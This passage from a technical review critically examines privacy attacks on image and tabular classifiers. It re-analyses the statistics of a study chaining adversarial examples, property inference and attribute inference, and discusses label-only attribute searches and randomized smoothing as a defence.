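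An attacker who wants to be sure about individuals needs a stricter measure, the share of members found when the attack wrongly flags only one non-member in 1,000. For the same black-box attack, that share rose from 0.004 to 0.006. With white-box access and a shadow model, it rose from 0.003 to 0.879, which is surprisingly high for a network that misclassifies a tenth of its training images.

The white-box results on Places are odd in a different way. For ResNet18, with part of the training set as auxiliary data, accuracy rose from 0.544 to 0.743, and the strict measure from 0.001 to 0.490. An attack that flags 49 percent of members and 0.1 percent of non-members has an accuracy of (0.490 + 0.999) / 2, or about 0.745. The attack could therefore get nearly all its accuracy by separating half the members almost perfectly from non-members, while learning little about the other half. The strict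 measure is also close to 0.5 for the other two networks. Overlapping distances like those that Xu and Li and colleagues found would not normally produce such a clean split. Liu and colleagues don't discuss the split, which might reflect something real about PGD or some difference in how the experiment processed members and non-members.

It is unclear what the black-box attack's extra input measured, or why it helped so much. The measurements came from Square Attack, which doesn't look for a small perturbation. Its L∞ version keeps nearly every pixel value at the edge of what ε permits throughout the search. A CIFAR10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so with ε = 8/255 the L2 size is about (8/255) × √3072 = 1.74, however near the decision boundary is. The size varies mainly because very dark and very bright pixels can't always change by the full ε. Repeating the search with a gradually increasing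 ε would give a real distance, but Liu and colleagues don't describe doing so. PGD suits this task better because its perturbation grows step by step.

### Gains in property inference

For property inference, the attacker follows the usual shadow-model procedure but also perturbs every query image against every model, including the target. For each model, the attack's classifier receives a single list containing the model's scores for all the query images, followed by the corresponding perturbation distances.

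Liu and colleagues tested the classifier on 100 models for each network and dataset, and accuracy rose in all nine cases. The standard errors in the table are calculated from their accuracies.

| Dataset | Network | Without distances | With distances | Gain in points | Standard error of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | DenseNet121 | 0.520 | 0.600 | 8 | 7.0 |
| CelebA | ResNet18 | 0.510 | 0.600 | 9 | 7.0 |
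| CelebA | VGG19 | 0.540 | 0.630 | 9 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR10 | DenseNet121 | 0.850 | 0.910 | 6 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 7 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR10 | VGG19 | 0.860 | 0.930 | 7 | 4.3 |
| Places | DenseNet121 | 0.620 | 0.750 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Places | ResNet18 | 0.750 | 0.830 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Places | VGG19 | 0.730 | 0.750 | 2 | 6.2 |

An accuracy p measured on 100 models has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/100). For the difference between two accuracies, treated as separate samples, the squared errors add up:

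standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/100 + p₂(1 − p₂)/100 )

Eight of the nine gains exceed one standard error, but only the gain for DenseNet121 on Places reaches two, the usual rough threshold for taking a difference seriously. The gain for ResNet18 on CIFAR10 falls just short of two. With nine comparisons, it would not be surprising for one to reach that threshold by chance.

Together, the results are much more convincing. If the distances made no difference and each change were equally likely to be an increase or a decrease, the chance of nine increases out of nine would be 1 in 512. The average gain is 7.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.0.

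The separate-samples calculation is also probably too cautious, because both versions of the attack were presumably tested on the same 100 models. If adding the distances corrected seven mistakes and caused none, a gain of seven points would be unlikely to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues don't report how many models each version got right that the other got wrong, so readers can't check whether this happened. On the other hand, these standard errors leave out the variation that would come from retraining the shadow models and the classifier.

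The accuracy expected from guessing is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues give 5:5 and 2:8 as an example of two proportions to distinguish. If these were the only options and equally common among the test models, guessing would be right half the time, and the original attack on CelebA would be barely better than guessing.

They describe the ResNet18 gain on CIFAR10 as equivalent to training at least 300 shadow models beyond the 100 they used, but they give no curve of accuracy against the number of shadow models to support this figure. The comparison also leaves out the queries and computation needed to measure the distances. An attacker who doesn't use distances sends each query image to the target once. If the search for each distance takes 100 queries, 1,000 query images require 100,000 queries to the target, and the attacker must repeat all the searches on every shadow model. An attacker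 with plenty of computing power but a limited number of queries would be better off training the extra shadow models.

### Why would the training proportions affect the distances?

Liu and colleagues expected distances to depend on the training proportions, and they take the higher accuracy as confirmation. They don't offer a mechanism for this dependence. The mechanism behind membership inference can't explain it, because none of the models were trained on the query images.

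Under-represented groups may be one reason the size of a perturbation reveals something about the training data. In *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu and colleagues cite research showing that models perform poorly on classes that are rare in the training data and that adversarial examples work better against those classes. If only 20 percent of the training images show animals, new animal images may lie closer to the decision boundary than they would in a model trained on equal numbers of images with and without animals.

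We can estimate the size of this effect with the logistic regression formula. Suppose a well-calibrated model only distinguishes animals from vehicles. When the share of animals in its training data falls from 50 to 20 percent, the odds of "animal" fall by a factor of four for every image, all else being equal. The value of w·x + b falls by ln 4, or about 1.39, which moves the boundary by 1.39 / ‖w‖, closer to animal images and further from vehicle images. An attacker could recognise this pattern, but in such a simple model they could already see it from the scores.

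With ten classes, it is less clear how a class's rarity affects distance to the boundary. The nearest boundary to a photograph of a cat is probably the one with dogs, and making both animals rarer by the same factor doesn't change the odds between them. The photograph's distance to the boundary might still shrink because the model has fewer cats to learn from, but the formula doesn't cover that.

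*Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) also connects property inference to differences between groups. It derives a limit on the attacker's accuracy from how far a model departs from equalised odds, a fairness criterion that requires equal error rates across groups. This fits the idea that the attacker detects how much worse the model treats one group, although the limit applies to property inference in general and is not specific to perturbation sizes.

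A less interesting explanation is that the attacker detects a change in how common the classes are. Property inference is supposed to reveal something unrelated to the model's task. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), for instance, uses the share of women in a smile detector's training data as an example. But in CIFAR10 and Places, the class determines the second property, since every cat is an animal and every kitchen is indoors. Changing the share of animals therefore changes the class frequencies, which affects overall performance. VGG19's test accuracy on CIFAR10 was 0.645 with a 5:5 split and 0.565 with a 2:8 split, and a classifier could use that difference to tell the models apart.

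*Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) shows how much such side effects can matter. It repeated an earlier property inference attack that had reached 97 and 100 percent accuracy on two tasks. Accuracy dropped, particularly on the first task, once the class proportions and dataset sizes were equal and the attacker's data no longer overlapped with the target's.

Liu and colleagues come closest to a clean test with CelebA, because eyebrows are not part of the class. The separation is still imperfect, since arched eyebrows and neckties are probably correlated in photographs of celebrities. The networks' test accuracy hardly changed with the proportion of arched eyebrows, at least for DenseNet121 and VGG19. Across the three networks, the original attack identified 157 of 300 models correctly using scores alone, and 183 with distances. If chance is one half, the first result is barely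 better than guessing and the second is a modest improvement.

Liu and colleagues report the attack's accuracy but not the distances for each group and training proportion. Those distances would show whether the rarer group moves closer to the boundary, whether all images move together, or whether the classifier relies on something else. Repeating the experiment with fixed class proportions would separate the second property's effect from that of the classes.

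## The chain from adversarial examples to attribute inference, as measured

Liu and colleagues ran the full chain on the same three networks and three image datasets as in their other experiments. The chain ends with a guess about the second property of a single photograph, such as whether a CelebA face has arched eyebrows.

### From perturbation sizes to a guess

The attacker starts with property inference, using perturbation sizes as an extra clue. A classifier trained on about 1,000 shadow models estimates p, the attribute's share in the target's training data, and gives a confidence c in that estimate. The attacker then resamples an auxiliary dataset of images labelled with the attribute, using the ratio

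ratio = c × (1 − p)

Liu and colleagues call this the empirical setting. In their theoretical setting, the attacker trusts the estimate completely, so c is 1. The two settings barely differ here, because c exceeded 0.95 with this many shadow models. If p is 0.2, the ratio is 0.80 in the theoretical setting and at least 0.76 in the empirical one.

The attacker then runs attribute inference as usual, training a two-layer network on the target's embeddings of the resampled images and applying it to the embedding of the victim's photograph. The adversarial examples can affect the final guess only by changing p or c.

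The whole chain is a white-box attack because it needs embeddings, although the property inference step uses only the model's scores. An attacker who can see inside the target could also infer the training proportions from its parameters or gradients, as earlier researchers did, but Liu and colleagues think this takes too much computation for large networks.

### Resampling towards what?

Liu and colleagues don't say exactly what the ratio measures, but it is probably the share of images with the attribute in the resampled dataset. In that case, if 20 percent of the target's training images show animals, the attacker would build an auxiliary dataset with up to 80 percent animals. Duddu and colleagues' rule for combining attacks would instead set the share at 20 percent, to match the training data.

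The confidence factor is also odd, because multiplying by c always lowers the attribute's share. With p and c both at 0.5, only a quarter of the resampled images would have the attribute, whereas an attacker who is unsure of the proportion might sensibly use equal numbers of images with and without it.

The choice of target models is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues used models trained on a 5:5 split for every attack except property inference. If they did so here too, the correct estimate is p = 0.5, and the formula gives a share between 47.5 and 50 percent. The attacker would train 1,000 shadow models and then balance the auxiliary dataset, which many people would do before training a classifier even without that estimate.

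The ratio is unlikely to be the rate at which the attacker keeps images with the attribute, with a corresponding rate for the others. At p = 0.5 both rates would be the same, so the dataset's proportions wouldn't change, which could hardly produce the large gains that Liu and colleagues report.

### What adversarial examples add

The table shows accuracy in the empirical setting, the only one in which Liu and colleagues report the full chain. They measured attribute inference on its own twice, once to compare it with property inference and once to compare it with the chain. Where the two results differ, the table gives both in that order.

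| Dataset | Network | Attribute inference alone | With property inference | Full chain | Added by adversarial examples, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | DenseNet121 | 0.712 | 0.780 | 0.792 | +1.2 |
| CelebA | ResNet18 | 0.736 / 0.500 | 0.772 | 0.782 | +1.0 |
| CelebA | VGG19 | 0.664 / 0.500 | 0.747 | 0.761 | +1.4 |
| CIFAR10 | DenseNet121 | 0.911 | 0.929 | 0.925 | −0.4 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 0.500 | 0.894 | 0.901 | +0.7 |
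| CIFAR10 | VGG19 | 0.905 / 0.500 | 0.921 | 0.938 | +1.7 |
| Places | DenseNet121 | 0.500 | 0.921 | 0.918 | −0.3 |
| Places | ResNet18 | 0.500 | 0.895 | 0.896 | +0.1 |
| Places | VGG19 | 0.910 / 0.500 | 0.937 | 0.919 | −1.8 |

Adding adversarial examples raised accuracy in six pairs and lowered it in three, for an average gain of 0.4 points with a standard error of about 0.4 points. If adversarial examples made no difference, accuracy would still rise in six or more of the nine pairs about a quarter of the time.

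Liu and colleagues don't report repeated runs, but their two sampling settings give some idea of how much accuracy ordinarily varies. They see little essential difference between the settings, yet switching from empirical to theoretical lowered ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 0.894 to 0.872 and raised it on Places from 0.895 to 0.909. The gains on CelebA are more consistent, at 1.0 to 1.4 points for all three networks, although all three would rise by chance one time in eight.

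Liu and colleagues conclude that chaining attacks significantly improves on the original method. The chain does outperform attribute inference alone, but nearly all of the improvement occurs without adversarial examples. They say this is because adversarial examples barely change the confidence of property inference, which the resampling uses.

The formula supports this explanation. With c already above 0.95, even perfect confidence would move the attribute's share in a balanced dataset by at most 2.5 percentage points. Adversarial examples could help more where property inference gave a wrong estimate of p, by correcting it, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often the estimates in this experiment were right.

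The same pattern appeared in a chain that ends in membership inference. For VGG19 on Places, membership inference alone had an accuracy of 0.630. Property inference raised it to 0.647, and adding adversarial examples raised it only to 0.652.

### An attack that always answers yes

In every case where attribute inference alone has an accuracy of 0.500, its F1 score is 0.667. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged images that really have the attribute, with recall, the share of images with the attribute that the attack flags. *Dikaios* gives the usual formula:

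F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 500 of 1,000 test images have the attribute and the attack flags all 1,000. Precision is 500/1,000 = 0.5 and recall is 500/500 = 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667. Accuracy is 0.5. Flipping a coin would give the same accuracy but an F1 of 0.5. These attacks therefore gave the same answer for every image.

An attribute inference attack can have a fairly high F1 score even when it does no better than chance. *Dikaios* includes an attack on a model trained on the records of law students, 57 percent of whom were men. The cut-off that maximised F1 gave a score of 0.72, with a recall of 1.00 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50, which means the attack had in effect labelled everyone as male.

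Liu and colleagues blame the failures on auxiliary data with a severe bias in the attribute's proportions. A simple model shows how severe the bias would have to be. Suppose the embedding reduces to one score, which follows a bell curve for images with the attribute and another of equal width for images without it. The curves' centres are d standard deviations apart. If a share π of the auxiliary images have the attribute, a well-trained classifier's cut-off moves by

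s = ln( π / (1 − π) ) / d

and its accuracy on balanced test data is

accuracy = ½ [ Φ(d/2 + s) + Φ(d/2 − s) ]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. The following table applies this formula to attacks of different strengths.

| Accuracy with balanced auxiliary data | 80% with the attribute | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
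| 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Imbalance makes a weak attack fail but affects a strong one much less. The attacks that had failed reached about 0.9 with property inference. For imbalance alone to reduce an attack of that strength to 0.500, well over 99 percent of the auxiliary images would need to have the attribute. The source of such a bias is unclear, because Liu and colleagues say they built the shadow data the same way as the target's training data, with balanced proportions for this kind of attack.

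A bias in the data should also affect the three networks similarly. But on CIFAR10, ResNet18 scored 0.500 while DenseNet121 and VGG19 scored above 0.9 in the same experiment. It seems more likely that training sometimes failed and left the attack's classifier giving the same answer for every input. Liu and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of 0.01, ten times the usual default for their optimiser, which could have caused the failures.

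### Baselines that disagree

The standalone attack should be the same in both experiments, but its accuracy differs for four of the nine pairs. For VGG19 on CIFAR10, the accuracy is 0.905 in the comparison with property inference and 0.500 in the comparison with the chain. The lower figure is exactly 0.500 in all four cases. Liu and colleagues don't mention the discrepancy.

The chain's average gain is 30.1 points over the baselines from the chain experiment, but 16.6 points over those from the property inference experiment. Even the smaller gain depends heavily on the three pairs whose baselines were 0.500 in both experiments. In the other six pairs, resampling guided by property inference added 4.1 points on average.

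Two of the chain's results also can't be right if the test data were balanced. With balanced data and an accuracy of a, the highest possible F1 score is 1/(2 − a), which an attack reaches by flagging every image that has the attribute. For DenseNet121 on CIFAR10, an accuracy of 0.925 allows an F1 score of at most 0.930, but Liu and colleagues report 0.937. For ResNet18 on Places, the limit is 0.906 and the reported score is 0.918. The test data may have been unbalanced in those runs, or somebody may have copied a number wrongly. Either way, differences of a few tenths of a point between columns are weak evidence.

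### Would moving the cut-off do as well?

CelebA gives the most useful comparison, because the standalone attack worked for all three networks in at least one experiment. On balanced test data, an accuracy of a and an F1 score of F determine the share t of images with the attribute that the attack labels correctly, and the share n for images without it:

t = F × (1 − a) / (1 − F)

n = 2a − t

For DenseNet121, the standalone accuracy was 0.712 and the F1 score was 0.771. These give t = 0.771 × 0.288 / 0.229 = 0.97 and n = 0.45. The attack flagged nearly all the faces with arched eyebrows, but also more than half of those without them.

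| Network | Arched, alone | Not arched, alone | Arched, with property inference | Not arched, with property inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 97% | 45% | 82% | 74% |
| ResNet18 | 93% | 54% | 86% | 69% |
| VGG19 | 97% | 36% | 79% | 71% |

Each percentage is the share of a group that the attack labelled correctly. Unbalanced auxiliary data are a plausible explanation here. In the bell-curve model, an attack that would score 0.78 with balanced data scores 0.70 when 80 percent of the images have the attribute, and it makes the same kind of mistake, labelling too many images as having the attribute.

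After resampling, the attack gave fewer positive predictions, but the two groups don't seem to have become easier to tell apart. In the bell-curve model, the distance d between the groups fell from 1.76 to 1.56 for DenseNet121, from 1.58 to 1.56 for ResNet18 and from 1.48 to 1.34 for VGG19. The attacker could therefore have kept the original classifier and moved its cut-off. With the best cut-off, the bell-curve model predicts accuracies of about 0.81, 0.79 and 0.77 for the three networks, slightly higher than the full chain's 0.792, 0.782 and 0.761. These predictions are rough because real scores may not follow bell curves of equal width, but they suggest that property inference added little beyond what moving the cut-off would have achieved.

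Experiments on other models show that moving the cut-off can work. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, inferred race and sex from the scores of models that had not received either as an input. As in *Dikaios*, they replaced the default cut-off of 0.5 with one chosen on the attacker's own labelled records. The new cut-off minimised

(1 − true positive rate)² + (false positive rate)²

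The attacker trains no shadow models and doesn't need to know the proportions in the target's training data.

Across four datasets, this raised balanced accuracy by about 7 points on average. For race in US census data, where 90 percent of people are white, balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.61, close to what the bell-curve model predicts for a weak attack. For race among criminal defendants in Florida, where the two groups are almost equal in size, it stayed at 0.62. For sex in a set of face photographs, where the original attack was already strong, it rose only from 0.77 to 0.79.

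Imbalance doesn't explain every gain. In a dataset of medical patients, 53 percent of whom were men, the new cut-off raised accuracy for sex from 0.55 to 0.62. Aalmoes and colleagues inferred attributes from output scores rather than embeddings, mostly for models trained on tables of personal records, so their gains may not carry over to image networks.

### The comparison nobody has run

Liu and colleagues compare resampling guided by property inference with no resampling. They don't test an attacker who balances the labelled data without property inference, or one who moves the cut-off. The attacker in this chain could do either, because they already need labels for the auxiliary images to train the final classifier. If the target models were trained on a 5:5 split, balancing the data would reproduce the theoretical setting exactly.

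Liu and colleagues argue that attackers can't fully remove the influence of bias in the target model without knowing its training proportions. This could be true in some cases. For example, a network that has seen few arched eyebrows may represent them less distinctly, so the attack's classifier might need extra examples of them. But the attacker can test for this by setting aside some labelled images, training the classifier with several different proportions, and keeping the one that works best on those images. This requires training a few two-layer networks instead of 1,000 image networks, and it directly measures how well the attack works.

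A fair test would use target models trained on a 2:8 split, so that the guided proportion differs from 50 percent. It would compare that proportion with equal numbers, the best proportion on held-out images, and a deliberately wrong estimate. If the wrong estimate worked equally well, property inference would be contributing nothing. There is some reason to suspect this on CelebA, where property inference with 100 shadow models was right only about half the time, yet resampling improved attribute inference for every network. However, Liu and colleagues used more shadow models for the resampling experiment, so those estimates may have been better.

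### Are these sensitive attributes?

Whether a photograph shows an animal or an indoor scene is not private information about anyone. The class also determines both attributes, so an attacker could infer them from the predicted label. ResNet18 classified 67.7 percent of CIFAR10 test images correctly, and this attacker would be right at least that often. If ResNet18's mistakes were spread evenly across the other nine classes, the attacker would be right about 82 percent of the time. The actual figure is probably higher because networks tend to confuse animals with other animals.

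This takes one query and no access to embeddings, yet it easily beats the standalone baseline of 0.500. The network computes its class scores from the second-to-last layer, so a classifier trained on that layer's embeddings should recognise animals well. The baseline's failure on these two datasets is therefore more surprising than the chain's success.

CelebA matches attribute inference more closely, because eyebrow shape is a personal characteristic and isn't part of the predicted class. The example is still mild, since anyone with the photograph can see the eyebrows. Liu and colleagues don't compare their attack with a classifier trained directly on the auxiliary photographs, so even here it is unclear how much the target model contributes.

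Duddu and colleagues give a more convincing example of one attack helping attribute inference, although the supporting attack is data reconstruction. They inferred sex from a smile detector trained on CelebA, and race from a model trained to predict sex on UTKFace. Their attacker used the target model's gradients to reconstruct some of its training photographs, then replaced part of the auxiliary data with them. With three quarters of the auxiliary data replaced, the AUC rose from 0.693 to 0.740 for sex and from 0.629 to 0.674 for race, averaged over five runs. Moving the cut-off can't explain these gains, because the AUC doesn't depend on it.

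### Later versions and replications

Liu and colleagues announced that they were releasing their code as a toolkit called CoAT, in which other researchers can replace the datasets, models and attacks. The paper seems to have remained a preprint for at least a year. Duddu and colleagues still cited it as a preprint in June 2026, and at about the same time CISPA, the German research centre where Yugeng Liu is a doctoral student, didn't list it among Liu's publications. Such lists are often out of date, so the omission is only weak evidence that no conference or journal had accepted the paper.

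The chain has no known replication. Duddu and colleagues cite only Liu and colleagues as evidence that property inference helps attribute inference.

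## Searching for the attribute value that changes the prediction

An attacker looking for an adversarial example wants a small change to any features of the input that flips the model's prediction. Some attribute inference attackers look for the same kind of flip but change only the sensitive attribute. If the prediction changes with the attribute's value, the model's prediction for a person's real record shows which values that person could have. This is the closest technical connection between the two attacks. Unlike the chain that Liu and colleagues tested, it doesn't involve statistics about the training data.

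### Trying every value

If a sensitive attribute has only a few possible values, an attacker can try them all. The label-only attack from *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* first looks for records where only one value leads the model to predict the person's true class, and guesses that value. Most records have no such value, because changing one attribute usually leaves the prediction unchanged or the model gets the class wrong whichever value is tried. The attacker therefore uses the records that do, labelled with those guesses, to train a second classifier that predicts the sensitive attribute for everyone from their class and other attributes.

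The researchers tried this on models that predict how happy people are in their marriage, whether they earn more than $50,000, and how they like their steak.

| Attribute to infer | Target model | Records | Exactly one value fits | Guess correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched X-rated films | Decision tree | 15,235 | 2,387 | 65% |
| Watched X-rated films | Neural network | 15,235 | 1,011 | 56% |
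| Married | Decision tree | 35,222 | 9,263 | 78% |
| Married | Neural network | 35,222 | 9,960 | 75% |
| Drinks alcohol | Decision tree | 331 | 49 | 98% |
| Age group | Decision tree | 331 | 75 | 96% |

The guesses in the last column are wrong only when the target model misclassifies the record. For each of these records, only one attribute value leads the model to the true class, and the attacker guesses that value. It is the person's real value exactly when the model classifies the record correctly. An attacker who knew the model's prediction for the person, instead of the true class, would never be wrong on these records.

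This helps explain the 96 percent for age groups. The researchers tested the attack on the 331 people whose steak preferences they had used to train the tree. Survey answers are unlikely to predict steak preferences that well, so the tree had probably memorised many of them. Across all 331 people, the label-only attack guessed the age group correctly 40 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for always guessing the most common group.

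The second classifier can also amount to little more than a simple rule. Against the decision tree that predicts income, it labelled 99.3 percent of high earners as married and 99.8 percent of everyone else as single. This was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for calling everyone single, but an attacker could have thought of the same rule without querying a model. The classifier's reliance on income also explains why hiding nine of the other attributes barely affected the attack.

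Jayaraman and Evans tested the version of this search that also uses confidence scores. For gender, it was more accurate than imputation without the model in census data (63 percent against 59 percent) but less accurate in hospital data (59 percent against 66 percent).

What the search can reveal depends on how often changing the attribute changes the prediction, a probability known as the attribute's influence. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks*, calculate the attacker's success for models whose inputs and output are all yes-or-no values. They assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely and that the attacker knows the model's output and all the other inputs:

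success rate = 1/2 + influence / 2

The attacker is always right when the two values lead to different predictions, and otherwise has to guess and is right half the time. No attacker can do better than this. Suppose a model outputs the majority among eleven yes-or-no answers. A single answer matters only when the other ten split five to five, which happens 24.6 percent of the time, so the attacker is right 62.3 percent of the time.

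An attribute's influence also affects whether people in the training data face a greater risk than others. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, show that overfitting can create this difference, but that the difference vanishes as influence grows, however badly the model overfits. A very influential attribute is easy to infer for everyone. The label-only attack worked about equally well on people inside and outside the training data. Evasion doesn't depend on membership either, since an attacker can alter any input.

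### Halving the range

Age has too many possible values for an attacker to try each one. The attacker could group ages into bins, but *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the exact age at which the prediction changes. The paper's attacker knows everything about the victim except age, has seen the label a service gave the victim, perhaps on a shared screen, and can query the model.

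Suppose the label is "high risk". The attacker keeps the victim's other attributes fixed and checks that the model predicts high risk at age 60 but not at age 0. The attacker then repeatedly tries the middle of the remaining range and keeps the half in which the prediction changes. If it changes at 36.5, the search begins like this:

| Query | Age tried | Prediction | The change lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
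| 1 | 30 | Not high risk | 30 and 60 |
| 2 | 45 | High risk | 30 and 45 |
| 3 | 37.5 | High risk | 30 and 37.5 |
| 4 | 33.75 | Not high risk | 33.75 and 37.5 |
| 5 | 35.625 | Not high risk | 35.625 and 37.5 |

After k queries, the range is 60/2ᵏ years wide. Narrowing it to 0.01 years requires 2ᵏ to be at least 6,000, which takes 13 queries. The range is then 60/8,192 = 0.007 years, or less than three days. With the two checks at the ends, the whole search takes 15 queries.

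The search locates the boundary this precisely, but the attacker learns only that the victim is between 36.5 and 60 years old. Further queries can't narrow this interval because they provide information only about the model. The attacker's only information about the victim is the one label the victim received.

An attacker who wants an adversarial example can use the same halving procedure on a straight line between two images that the model classifies differently. That line can run in any direction, while the age search can change only the age.

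### The two distances in a linear classifier

A linear classifier, such as a logistic regression, predicts one class if the score w·x + b is positive and the other if it is negative. We can call the score for a particular input its margin, m. A change r brings the input to the decision boundary when w·r = −m.

The size of w·r is at most ‖w‖ · ‖r‖, so r must have a length of at least |m| / ‖w‖. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the change that achieves this minimum:

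r = −(m / ‖w‖²) · w

Each step moves the input straight toward the decision boundary. For deep networks, the method treats the network as linear around the current input, takes this step, and repeats until the prediction changes.

Now suppose the attacker may change only the first attribute, by an amount t. The condition becomes w₁t = −m, so the prediction flips at a distance of |m| / |w₁|.

With w = (3, 4) and m = 10, the length of w is 5. The nearest adversarial example is 10/5 = 2 away, at r = (−1.2, −1.6). If only the first attribute changes, it must change by 10/3 ≈ 3.33.

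For a linear classifier, the smallest change to one attribute that flips the prediction is never shorter than the smallest change across all attributes, because |w₁| is at most ‖w‖. The same is true of nonlinear classifiers, since an attacker who can change any attribute can choose to change only the sensitive one. If the prediction flips when someone's age changes by two years, there must be an adversarial example at least that close. A small change can therefore flip the prediction for any input whose sensitive attribute is confined to a narrow interval.

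A fragile input, however, doesn't necessarily have a tight interval. With weights of (0.03, 5) and the same margin, the nearest adversarial example is still about 2 away, but the first attribute alone would have to change by 333 to flip the prediction. If the first weight is zero, no change in that attribute can flip it.

The gap grows with the number of attributes. If n attributes have equal weights, the change along one of them must be √n times as long as the shortest change. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR10 image, that is a factor of 55. An image can therefore be easy to push across the boundary even though no single number in it has much effect. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* similarly concludes that attribute inference isn't a realistic threat when a dataset has many attributes, because the prediction is likely to depend very little on each one.

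These comparisons use the L2 norm. Under the L1 norm, which sums the absolute changes, the nearest adversarial example changes only the attribute with the largest weight. In the example with weights of 3 and 4, this is the second attribute, and the distance is 10/4 = 2.5. If that attribute is the sensitive one, the two searches find the same point. Under the L∞ norm, the nearest adversarial example is 10/(3 + 4) ≈ 1.43 away.

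For a linear classifier, the nearest adversarial example also reveals where the attribute search would end:

t = ‖r‖² / r₁

In the example, t = 4 / (−1.2) = −3.33. The attacker can do the same for every other attribute, so one adversarial example can replace the separate searches. This is a possible direct link from adversarial examples to attribute inference, but it would rarely be worth using. The label-only method that Choquette-Choo and colleagues used to measure distances took about 2,500 queries per record, enough for more than 160 separate age searches. An attacker with white-box access could read the weights instead. The formula is only approximate on a curved boundary. The Aalto group found no experiments on any direct link between the two attacks.

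The search for an attribute also produces an input just across the decision boundary. But if the prediction for a 50-year-old changes at 36.5, the age in that input is 13.5 years too low, which is not a small change.

### One guarantee against both searches

If no change smaller than R can flip the prediction, an attacker can't find an adversarial example within that distance or flip the prediction by changing the sensitive attribute by less than R. Jin and colleagues use this to define privacy. An input x has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, the model gives the same prediction for every input less than R away from x.

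They obtain R through randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its input many times. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that the original classifier predicts most often for these noisy copies. If the most common class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, its prediction can't change within an L2 distance of

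R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given share of the curve lies. The proof for two classes looks for the original classifier that a shift δ would harm most. This turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the shift lowers the probability of the most common class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.64.

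Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, offers no such proof. But smoothing takes a lot of computation and makes the model less accurate. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. They could guarantee a correct prediction against changes of length 0.5 for 49 percent of images, using a smoothed network that was right on 67 percent of unaltered images. For changes of length 3, which required more noise, they could guarantee a correct prediction for 12 percent of images, and the network was right on 44 percent of unaltered ones. The number of noisy copies also limits R. Even if all N copies receive the same label, R can be at most σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

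Jin and colleagues prove two consequences for privacy. Suppose an attacker sees one label and must decide whether it belongs to x or to a nearby input x′, each equally likely. With probability at least 1 − α, both inputs have the same label and the attacker can only toss a coin. In the remaining cases, the attacker is at best always right. The success rate is therefore at most

(1 − α)/2 + α = 1/2 + α/2

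With α = 0.01, this is 50.5 percent.

The other result concerns a single numerical attribute. Changing it by less than R moves the whole input by less than R, so the prediction stays the same. The attacker therefore can't rule out any value within R of the true one, which leaves an interval of possible values at least 2R long, unless it extends past the attribute's limits.

Smoothing can provide this guarantee without making anything more private. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear classifier doesn't change its predictions and that the certified radius R is exactly |m| / ‖w‖. In the example with weights of 3 and 4, R is 2 and the guaranteed interval is 4 long. With or without smoothing, the prediction flips only if the first attribute falls by 3.33, and never if it rises, so the attacker learns the same amount either way.

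The 50.5 percent limit also assumes an exact majority vote, which no service can compute for a neural network. In the worst case, the model assigns the most common class to barely more than half of the noisy copies of an input just inside the radius R, so a vote among a limited number of copies could go either way. If the label for x is stable, an attacker could then tell the two inputs apart about 75 percent of the time. Cohen and colleagues also noticed that an attacker can often make the sampled classifier abstain by moving an input by slightly less than R. They suggest certifying a radius within which the most common class wins by a clear margin.

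### The insurance experiment

Jin and colleagues tested the age search on 100,000 medical insurance records, 37 percent of which are flagged as high risk. They trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict the flag, and it was right for every record in the test set. For people whom both the original model and its smoothed version labelled high risk, they then searched for the youngest age at which each person would keep that label and measured the interval from that age to 60.

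The age search doesn't use adversarial examples, and the researchers didn't try to evade the insurance model. The experiment therefore tests a defence that applies to both attacks, not a chain from one to the other. These results use 5,000 noisy copies per prediction:

| Noise σ | Median interval left to the attacker | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 23.50 years | 100% |
| 0.1 | 23.42 years | 99.86% |
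| 0.6 | 27.73 years | 92.86% |
| 1.0 | 29.96 years | 84.21% |

The strongest noise lengthened the median interval by about six and a half years and lowered accuracy by nearly 16 points. A model that classified nobody as high risk would be right 63 percent of the time. With only 1,000 copies, the strongest noise gave a shorter interval (28.37 years) and lower accuracy (81.95 percent). Because extra computation improved both, Jin and colleagues argue that smoothing protects people by hiding fine detail, not by making the model worse.

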